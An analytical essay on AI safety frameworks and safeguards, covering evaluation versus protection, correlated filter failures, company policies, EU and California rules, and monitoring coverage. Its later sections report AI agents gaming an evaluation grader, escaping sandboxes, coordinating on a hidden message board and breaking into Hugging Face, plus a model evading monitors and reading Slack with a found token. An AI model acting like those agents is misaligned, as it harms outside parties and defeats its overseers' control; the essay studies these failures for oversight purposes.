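Suppose a filter lets through 5 of every 100 dangerous requests, and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the evaluation missed a dangerous skill. The expected number of harmful answers is then 0.5 per 100 dangerous requests. If the model did have the skill, a second deployed layer that stopped 90% of what the filter missed would give the same average. But over 1,000 dangerous requests, the second layer would leave about 5 harmful answers, while the filter and evaluation alone would leave either none or about 50, because a skill the evaluation missed is available for every request that gets past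 the filter.

OpenAI comes close to this confusion in its framework, where a table headed "Types of safeguards" includes the claim that a model lacks the capability to act autonomously. But in a more detailed table in the appendix, OpenAI says that no safeguard applies to this claim because it rests on capability evaluations. OpenAI therefore recognises the difference, though a reader who counted the safeguards in the shorter table would count one too many.

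### One classifier as grader and filter

Evidence and protection can also fail together. Suppose red-teamers get a model to produce 100 harmful answers, and its output filter blocks 80 of them. If the developer then uses the filter's classifier, at the same threshold, to grade the 20 that got through, the classifier will mark them all as harmless because it has already failed to recognise them as harmful. The measured leak rate will be zero however bad the filter is.

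After release, the classifier misses the same kinds of answers, so the filter passes them to real users and monitoring based on the classifier records no incidents. The developer can cite a passed test, a filter and a log with no incidents, but all three depend on one classifier being right. Using a separate grader trained on the same labelled examples helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found a related effect when one model graded another's answers. The graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers.

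Human graders can check a sample of the answers that the filter allowed. Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no human labels. It gives two overseers a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", in separate questions. If both overseers accept both claims, they share at least one error. The check can't detect the worst case, in which both overseers consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

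Repairs can also create shared blind spots. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, which extends Eckhardt and Lee's model, examines how debugging can make each software version more reliable while making the versions less diverse. If engineers repair two filters using the same failed tests, both filters improve on those cases but may keep the weaknesses that the tests missed.

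### Unlike layers and a test of the whole stack

A developer can reply that stacked protections don't have to be similar. Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over pairs of programs drawn from one population, and they pointed out that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs. Such a pair never fails together, which is better than you would expect from multiplying their failure rates. Engineers can aim for this by using different mechanisms. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) recommends protections that differ in what they measure, how they act or where they get their power. For an AI agent, a sandbox with no network connection blocks an attack on an outside server even if no classifier flags the command.

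Yang's results support this reply. One protection Yang tested was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns without using a language model. The rules and one of the Claude judges together missed 1.3% of the dangerous actions, close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplying their separate miss rates. But 1.3% is only 7 actions out of 560, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 2.6%, and Yang says the data do not establish independence. A layer can also fail independently of the others and still catch too little. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in an unfamiliar set about cloud services and similar systems.

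To find out whether layers complement each other, a developer has to run every layer on every harmful request, including requests that another layer has already blocked, and count how many get past all of them. The developer can't calculate this number from the layers' separate miss rates. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

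Correlations between pairs of layers aren't enough to determine how often all the layers fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that two groups of models can have the same error rates and the same pairwise correlations but differ in how often every model fails at once. On one set of mathematics problems, all 67 models tested were wrong together 5.2% of the time, more than twice the rate predicted by a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations.

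OpenAI's framework sets a method and a threshold for measuring each safeguard, and also calls for an assessment of the whole deployment's residual risk. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says that testing all the safeguards at once is often difficult, and gives this as a reason to test components separately, as Clymer and colleagues do with account bans. Separate testing is reasonable if the developer also checks how the components interact. For instance, if account bans depend on the filter's flags, a jailbreak that the filter misses will not lead to a ban.

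By the rule of three, a developer who wants to show that fewer than 0.25% of harmful requests get past the whole stack needs to test about 1,200 independent harmful requests without any getting through. The result applies only to requests like those in the test. The dangerous actions in Yang's test came from fixed collections, and nobody adapted them to the protections. An attacker who knows both the rules and the judge will look for actions that neither catches, so red-teamers also need to attack the assembled stack and change their methods as they learn what gets through.

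## How company frameworks and laws treat the two

Company frameworks and laws set the rules for releasing models. These rules can separate evidence from protection or blur the two, depending on what triggers a requirement, what counts as a protection, what evidence is required to show that the protection works, and what must stay true after release.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability thresholds in each area. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, for instance by automating whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands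 of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A finding about capability therefore triggers the safeguard requirements. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best supporting software they have, and OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

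OpenAI covers capability and protection in separate documents. A Capabilities Report gives the test results. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

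For each safeguard, OpenAI chooses a measure of effectiveness and a level the safeguard has to reach. OpenAI's examples of measures include the resources red-teamers need to find a jailbreak, the number of accounts they can open without detection, and the time OpenAI takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak. OpenAI can measure repair time only on products already in use, so a new type of safeguard will have no such record at launch.

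Under its earlier framework, from December 2023, OpenAI graded each model with and without mitigations, and could release it only if the grade with mitigations was "medium" or lower. To get that grade, it repeated the capability tests on the protected model. Refusals lower a score on these tests just as a lack of knowledge does, so OpenAI was using a capability evaluation to evaluate safeguards. It corrected this mistake in version 2 of the framework, and calls the earlier approach "flawed" in the change log.

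OpenAI's framework requires less after release. The company must reassess a model if a significant change, such as letting customers fine-tune it, means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. It also promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working. It has replaced occasional safety drills with continuous red-teaming but does not require safeguards to pass their tests again at set intervals, so a filter that slowly gets worse will prompt a review only if somebody notices.

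OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It would have to announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. The protection OpenAI requires can therefore fall even though the model is no less dangerous.

The weakest point of the text is its standard that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, because OpenAI does not define the phrase. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, calls the High standard "super vague" and objects that the same words would fit any level of danger. OpenAI presents its lists of safeguards and tests as illustrations and notes that many of the techniques need more research. That is a fair reason to avoid a fixed checklist, but it leaves outsiders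 unable to tell when a Safeguards Report should fail.

### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to test the rules for Critical capabilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI no longer had evidence that the model was below the threshold, but it had not yet shown that the model had reached it.

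OpenAI responded mainly by adding protection. It isolated testing environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. It also arranged for government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model, which would supply more evidence. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding protection as one response to a gap in knowledge.

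OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explained how the new monitoring works. Classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Up to an hour could therefore pass before anyone intervenes, which is a long time if an agent is already inside someone's server. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

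By 1 September, OpenAI had the missing evidence and rated Astra Critical. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

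OpenAI's benchmark results were for Astra with the access it planned to give approved defenders, not for the default product. That was the right choice for assessing the hazard, but the results don't show what an ordinary customer can do, which depends on the safeguards.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement, and gave seven points as the most important things to know about the launch's safety. Most of them combine evidence with protection:

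| OpenAI's point | Evidence | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Astra is Critical for cybersecurity | Capability tests | Isolation, encryption and monitoring during development |
| It resists jailbreaks better | Jailbreak tests | Trained refusals, stricter for high-risk accounts |
| It is better aligned | Behavior tests and replayed Codex tasks | Trained respect for restrictions |
| OpenAI monitors it for misalignment | None given | Classifiers that can stop work involving tools |
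| It is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | Tests in which it evaded monitors | None |
| It acts more responsibly in browsers and workplaces | Behavior and prompt-injection tests | Trained caution |
| It is safer in higher-risk scenarios | Tests on difficult conversations | Trained responses, with stricter limits for under-18s |

The point about monitoring is the only one that describes a protection without any test result. OpenAI states that the monitoring covers all tool use in the released product, which answers the question about operation, but gives no rate at which the monitor catches misbehavior. The next point is evidence against this protection, since Astra can sometimes evade such monitors. To its credit, OpenAI put this unfavourable finding in its short summary, where most readers would see it.

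The seventh point mixes results from tests run with and without safeguards. According to the Astra system card, OpenAI ran its general tests on difficult conversations without the safeguards around the model, but tested the model's treatment of teenagers with the protections for under-18s in place. A reader of the summary cannot tell whether the improvement came from the model or the safeguards.

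Most of the favourable evidence also compares Astra with its predecessor, and a comparison cannot show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the replay of Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is much better at breaking into computers. If Astra misbehaved half as often and an average incident did three times as much damage, the expected harm would be 50% higher.

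OpenAI can reply that its Safety Advisory Group worked from an internal Safeguards Report, so the decision was not based on a seven-point summary. The system card contains a public version of the report, without the details that would help attackers, and this version is much closer to a safety argument than the summary is. It separates misuse by people from unauthorised actions by the model and lists the disasters that the safeguards have to prevent, including a self-spreading attack on widely used software and the disruption of industrial control systems. It assesses whole campaigns as well as single requests, because a user can assemble an attack from steps that each look permissible.

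The public version also addresses protections that fail together. OpenAI trained Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. That removes one shared cause of failure, but two filters built separately can still fail on the same inputs, as the students' programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The refusals alone handled 99.8% of the most severe biology prompts safely, up from 94.3% for Sol, but they also turned away slightly more harmless requests. OpenAI reports these figures as evidence about the model's own responses and discusses its classifiers elsewhere.

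OpenAI's summary lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process" alongside isolation and encryption among the steps that secured Astra's development. The evaluation is a check the model must pass before internal use, but isolation and encryption continue to limit what the model or a thief can do afterwards.

### The missing standard for Critical models

When OpenAI wrote version 2 of the framework, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It had to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework's tables of possible safeguards and tests cover only the High level.

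On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that most of the document dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI nevertheless released Astra under the existing framework two weeks after the promise, and does not appear to have published a successor by early December.

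Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt is debatable. It stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, but other training and evaluation of Astra continued where the work met the new security rules. OpenAI could reasonably argue that those rules were the Critical standard, and that the framework required it to specify a standard, not to publish one. But this also means that when OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient on 1 September, outsiders had no published standard for Critical models to compare them with.

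Two later documents fill part of the gap. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says OpenAI is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes what the company now does at each stage of a model's life. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese press account, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it cannot yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. When staff start to use a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack and source code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment,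 classifiers and monitoring. After public release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious users and can connect activity across several accounts.

This scheme separates evidence from protection more clearly than version 2 does. Its four layers are alignment, isolation, blocking, and monitoring with a response. Each can prevent or limit harm during use. Evaluations are separate from these layers and belong to the safety review that a model and its safeguards must pass before moving to the next stage.

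The document also says that one protection, a central control system, can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. A fast switch is useful, but the 35 seconds don't include the time someone takes to decide to use it. 日本時事新聞 also describes an incident in September in which monitoring took less than 15 minutes to catch a research agent sending questions to an outside chatbot. A person began to review the case three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours.

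### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic used to tie protection to capability more rigidly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. When a model reached a capability threshold, the policy required a matching set of security and deployment protections. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with weapons. OpenAI reasoned the same way about Astra fifteen months later.

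In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's policy replaced the fixed levels with Risk Reports. Anthropic uses these to explain what its models can do, how they might cause harm, which mitigations are active and how much risk it thinks remains. Version 3.4 lists evidence and mitigations separately. It also requires Anthropic to either act as described or report the deviation.

That requirement concerns whether a protection is operating, which test results cannot establish. Suppose Anthropic describes a filter that screens all traffic, and an engineer later exempts one product to make it faster. Under the rule, Anthropic must restore the filter there or disclose the exemption. A framework that required only red-team results might never reveal the exemption, because the filter would still pass its tests wherever it ran.

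The rule requires Anthropic to describe its protection accurately, but it does not set how strong that protection must be. Anthropic could weaken a filter and still comply with this part of the policy by describing the weaker filter correctly. Under the old levels, Anthropic would have broken the policy if a filter no longer met the required standard, even if it described the filter honestly. Critics see the new version as a retreat partly for this reason, but mainly because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

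Anthropic argues in its defence that a pause by one company does little good if less careful competitors carry on, and that evaluations had become too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a fixed line. The point about evaluations is strong, because a rule that depends on a clear test result fails when test results become unclear. But it is a better argument for replacing the trigger than for loosening the requirements it sets off. A policy can require strong protection whenever the evidence is unclear, as Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 shows.

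### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also starts from capability. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without mitigations. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies safety and security mitigations before a model reaches one of these levels, as part of normal development. Besides early-warning tests, its risk assessment includes a full analysis of the model's capabilities and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, added another type of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain areas.

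An explicit decision about acceptability is valuable because it requires someone to connect the test results to the protections. Without it, a company can file a good capability report about one danger and a good list of safeguards against a different one. The framework also calls for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached a relevant level.

Google DeepMind's practice has been harder to follow than the text of its framework, since a framework can require the right kind of argument without giving the public evidence that anyone used it to make a decision. The six outside reviewers of the company's scheming safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro could not tell whether the case had influenced the release.

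### xAI and the MASK score

The 2025 version of the Risk Management Framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seems to be the clearest case of an evaluation replacing a protection. For the risk that people lose control of an AI system, xAI's criterion for accepting a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public benchmark for honesty.

MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when the prompt pressures it to say something else, for example by telling it to defend a company whose product has failed. The neutral answer is used to establish what the model takes to be true, and contradicting it under pressure counts as a lie. This separates dishonesty from ignorance, since a model that is mistaken gives the same wrong answer both times.

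By the removal test, the score is evidence, and its use as an acceptance criterion makes it a release gate, not a deployed protection.

But alongside the score, xAI also said that it trained its models to be honest and controllable and used system prompts to instruct them not to deceive. Those measures operate during use, and MASK gives some indication of whether they work. The framework therefore includes protections, a test of them and a pass mark, the same arrangement set out in OpenAI's framework.

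The problem is inferring the risk from the score. A model could pass while lying in 49% of the benchmark's situations. It could also stop passing without becoming more dangerous, or pass and still take unauthorised actions, as Astra did when it used a token it had found to read Slack messages. MASK measures what a model says under pressure in a conversation. Loss of control would probably involve long tasks, software tools and chances to disable oversight, and a question about a faulty product resembles none of these.

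The best defence of xAI's criterion is that it set a numerical limit on dishonesty. Anyone could work out that a model with a dishonesty rate of 0.6 had failed, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can work out whether a given set of safeguards "sufficiently minimizes" a risk. The benchmark is also public, so outsiders can repeat the measurement, and xAI planned to add thresholds on other benchmarks. Widespread lying is a reasonable warning sign because people can correct a system more easily if it tells them the truth about what it has done.

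This defence justifies using MASK as one test among several, but not letting a single score decide whether loss-of-control risk is acceptable. The mistake in relying on a single score is more the missing premise described earlier, that the test predicts behavior in real use, than a confusion about what a benchmark is.

### The EU Code and California's SB 53

Two sets of public rules now supplement these company policies. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signatories can use its safety and security chapter to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and places its main duties on large developers.

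| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Assess the risks, put robust mitigations in place, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office | Monitor the model, update the report when its basis weakens and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a transparency report by the time of release | Follow the published framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

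The EU Code sets more requirements for the substance of a safety argument than SB 53, which lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards but requires it to follow the framework it publishes. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company therefore takes a greater risk if it carelessly claims in its published framework that a filter covers every product.

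OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, translates these duties into company rules. OpenAI must record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Further training that changes the model's capabilities, a new integration that increases the risk or a serious incident could each require an updated report in the EU. The update requirement addresses the assumption, usually unstated in arguments from a passed test, that the released system stays the same.

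OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider this routine update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. This condition is confused, because a filter can get worse, or attackers can learn to get around it, while the model's capabilities stay the same. OpenAI would still have a general duty to update a report whose basis has weakened, but someone would have to discover the weakness without the help of the routine review.

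For harmful manipulation, such as covert political campaigns, OpenAI favours deployed protection over pre-deployment evidence. It argues that monitoring may suit these risks better than evaluations because much of the danger lies in how people use a model at scale. This is plausible, since a monitor can find a network of fake accounts that no test of a single conversation would reveal. But without an estimate of the hazard, it is hard to say how much monitoring would be enough.

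The legal document is also weaker than the voluntary one on halting development. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but it designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that California's law requires. That document contains no explicit instruction to halt development of a Critical model. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk is too high, and may approve a model with acceptable risk for further development. The clearest promise to stop is therefore in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can revise on its own terms.

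The legal document sets a lower bar for catastrophe than the Preparedness Framework. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the framework's threshold is thousands of deaths. A model could therefore pose a risk that OpenAI has to address under the law but that falls outside the company's own definition of severe harm.

### Are the texts or their use to blame?

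The texts mostly distinguish evidence from protection. OpenAI covers them in separate reports, Anthropic lists them separately, and the EU Code requires both an assessment of the risk and mitigations that withstand attack. OpenAI fails to keep them apart in the exception to its six-month review and in listing a missing capability among its types of safeguards. But a careful reader would not conclude from these documents that passing an evaluation stops attacks.

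The confusion arises more often when companies apply the rules and announce the results. OpenAI's seven points on Astra put tests, trained behavior and monitoring in one list, so readers have to work out which result supports which protection. The fuller argument was in a report that the public could read only in summary. Outside evaluators who work inside the company, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes, may be able to check more of that argument.

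A different weakness of the texts is that they seldom state how much protection is enough. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from December 2025, gives some support for this view. It graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

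Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a statement of the capabilities at which development would pause, and a systematic search for unknown risks. The grades apply to documents, so they do not measure whether a company follows its framework or how well it protects people. They also predate Anthropic's change of policy and the release of Astra. Still, the lack of a numerical limit on risk also made OpenAI's decision on Astra hard to check.

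Even perfectly sorted evidence cannot show that a safeguard is adequate without a limit on how many successful attacks the developer will accept. A developer may correctly report, with good evidence, that a filter stops 95% of attacks and that the model behind it is extremely dangerous. Whether to release the model still depends on that limit, which almost none of these documents give.

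## Whether a protection runs where the harm occurs

If a company set a limit on successful attacks, it could not show that it met the limit with a filter's test score alone, because the filter may be off where the harm occurs. Coverage, the share of relevant activity on which a protection is on, matters as much as how well the protection works.

### Three rates and their product

Monitoring prevents harm only if it is running, notices the harmful activity and leads to a response before the damage is done:

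share of harm stopped = coverage × catch rate × share of alerts acted on in time

Suppose a company's agents attempt 1,000 equally harmful actions in a year. A monitor covers 98% of them and catches 95% of those it covers, and staff act in time on half of its alerts. The share of harm stopped is

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.466

The company stops about 466 actions. Of the rest, 20 happen where the monitor is not running, 49 get past it, and 465 go ahead even though it raised an alert. The 95% catch rate is about twice the share of harm that the company prevents. Faster responses would help far more than a better monitor:

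| Change | Share of harm stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| Coverage rises from 98% to 100% | 47.5% |
| Catch rate rises from 95% to 100% | 49.0% |
| Timely response rises from 50% to 90% | 83.8% |

A filter that blocks automatically acts without waiting for staff, so with the same coverage and catch rate it would stop 93% of the harm. But AI companies often review their own agents' work only afterwards. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which a monitor model reads transcripts of what agents have done and people judge the cases it flags. A response can then come in time only to stop the harm from spreading or the agent from repeating it.

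A developer can multiply these rates without assuming they are independent, unlike the miss rates of two filters. The developer only has to measure the catch rate on activity the monitor covers, and the response rate on alerts the monitor actually raises. The product goes wrong when the developer uses a rate measured in a different setting, such as a catch rate from short chats for agents that work for days.

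Coverage also has to be measured as a share of expected harm, not of traffic. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents covered more than 99.9% of their traffic, according to IT Brief UK. This is excellent coverage of coding, but the figure doesn't measure coverage of other work. Suppose coding makes up 99% of what a company's agents do and cybersecurity evaluations make up 1%, but half of the expected harm comes from the evaluations. A monitor that covers all the coding and none of the evaluations would cover 99% of the activity but only 50% of the expected harm.

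### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's monitoring of coding did not cover the evaluation that agents were working on when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the classifiers, system prompts and automatic reviewer it uses in its products. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

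Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection. It could install software from an internal package server, and that server could reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence, which starts during the training of research models:

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents on the package server | – |
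| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | At about this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Discovered the break-in on the server, took it offline and rebuilt it |
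| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and started a new message board | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert and began to stop the runs |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

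The agents were trying to pass a test that many of them could not pass honestly. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already worked out the "flag", a piece of text meant to prove success. They expected the grader to check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to fool the grader. They attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how agents obtained the flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

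ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the CEO, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study. OpenAI published its technical report a month later and was candid about what it had missed.

### What was running in July

The production safeguards had no coverage, so how well they worked made no difference. The same was true of OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that before July these monitors ran on many of OpenAI's most advanced training runs and on a large majority of internal coding, but not on the evaluations in the incident.

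Two other protections were running. One was the sandbox, which OpenAI had tested and validated. The agents escaped it through previously unknown flaws, so better coverage would not have helped. The other was a security tool that monitors OpenAI's research systems, which raised an alert two weeks before the break-in. The responders worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and a route into the network, but still let the evaluation continue.

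After the server failed on 4 July, OpenAI treated the problem as a flaw in the server. It closed the route the agents had used and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. The agents still faced impossible tasks, and by 8 July they had found another route. The leaders handling the response did not grasp the importance of the message board, although another team had seen agents using one in May. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

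Even on 19 July, OpenAI responded more slowly than the agents acted. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 the agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, and OpenAI began to stop the runs at 17:37.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters, because a test cannot measure what a model can do if filters keep blocking it. That reason does not apply to monitoring, since a monitor that only reads a transcript does not lower the model's score. OpenAI later ran its honeypot test of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards that monitored the model without blocking it.

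A monitor that can stop a run is harder to combine with a hacking test, because it may stop the agent for doing what the testers asked. Developers can avoid this by aiming the monitor at the boundary of the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to aggressively probe or escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The agent can still attack its assigned target, so the developer can measure its hacking ability while the classifier is running.

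### "Would have detected"

OpenAI's technical report argues that the company's production guardrails "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". The evidence comes from tests OpenAI ran afterwards, and those tests support different conclusions.

OpenAI says the production classifiers would have flagged the high-risk answers that models gave in ExploitGym. But ExploitGym's tasks are to attack software, so a classifier that looks for attack code would flag an honest attempt as well as the break-in. The result shows that the classifiers would have interrupted the evaluation, which is why OpenAI had turned them off, but not that they can distinguish an agent attacking its assigned target from one attacking an unrelated party. METR had trouble with the same classifiers when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the incident, and OpenAI had to give it access without them. METR thought the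 classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this.

OpenAI also built a propensity evaluation that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its assignment while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when the model had the system prompt and supporting software of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The baseline was the rate on the same kind of work with the short, generic prompts that OpenAI uses for research models.

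A hundredfold reduction in attacks is impressive, but it is not a form of detection. OpenAI doesn't give the baseline rate or the number of runs, and "can drop" may describe the best result rather than the typical one. If attacks originally occurred in 5% of runs, a hundredfold reduction would leave them in one run in 2,000. By the rule of three, OpenAI would need about 6,000 runs without an attack to support a rate that low.

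Even one attacker in 2,000 agents would matter at the scale of the July evaluation, which launched tens of thousands of agents. A batch of 20,000 would still contain about ten attackers, and what one agent discovers can help all the others. A single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials that made the attack possible and posted them on the message board. But ten agents might never have formed a working group. An experiment would have to include a shared message board to show which effect is stronger.

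The automatic reviewer is a second model that checks any agent action requiring special permissions before it runs. OpenAI replayed some of the recorded runs and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI does not say how many runs it replayed, how it chose them or how many harmless actions the reviewer flagged. Replaying a run also does not test how the agent would react to a refusal, and the agents in July looked for a way around each obstacle. Refusals would still have slowed them down and produced more alerts. In OpenAI's products, the reviewer is a mode the company recommends to customers, so its coverage depends on how many of them use it.

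OpenAI's claim about chain-of-thought monitoring is the most specific. OpenAI says its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behavior. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI tested the monitor on an incident it had already used to improve it, so a good result was to be expected.

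Staff also have to act on an alert. One reached OpenAI's staff on 27 June, and they left the run going. OpenAI now requires staff to pause the work after a serious alert unless they can quickly show that it is false, and this rule might well have changed the outcome. The claim that OpenAI would have prevented the break-in therefore depends on the new rule as much as on the new monitor.

These tests do support the narrower conclusion that the July incident is poor evidence of how often a customer's coding agent would attack another company. The July agents ran without protections directly relevant to what they did, and OpenAI is right to object to inferring the product's risk from the behavior of an unprotected model.

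A replay estimates the formula's catch rate for one known incident. It can't estimate coverage, which was zero, or how quickly staff would have responded. The 700 attacking agents copied one another's methods, so they don't count as 700 independent trials.

OpenAI could run a more convincing test by applying the monitor, as it stood on 7 July, to all of that month's training and evaluation runs, including the harmless ones. It could then report when the first useful alert would have appeared and how many false alarms staff would have handled by then. To test the current monitor, it would need incidents that weren't used to design it. The September incident with the outside chatbot is closer to such a test because the monitoring was live. The long delay in that incident came between catching the agent and stopping it.

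### What METR found and could check

OpenAI invited METR to examine the agents' behavior independently. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

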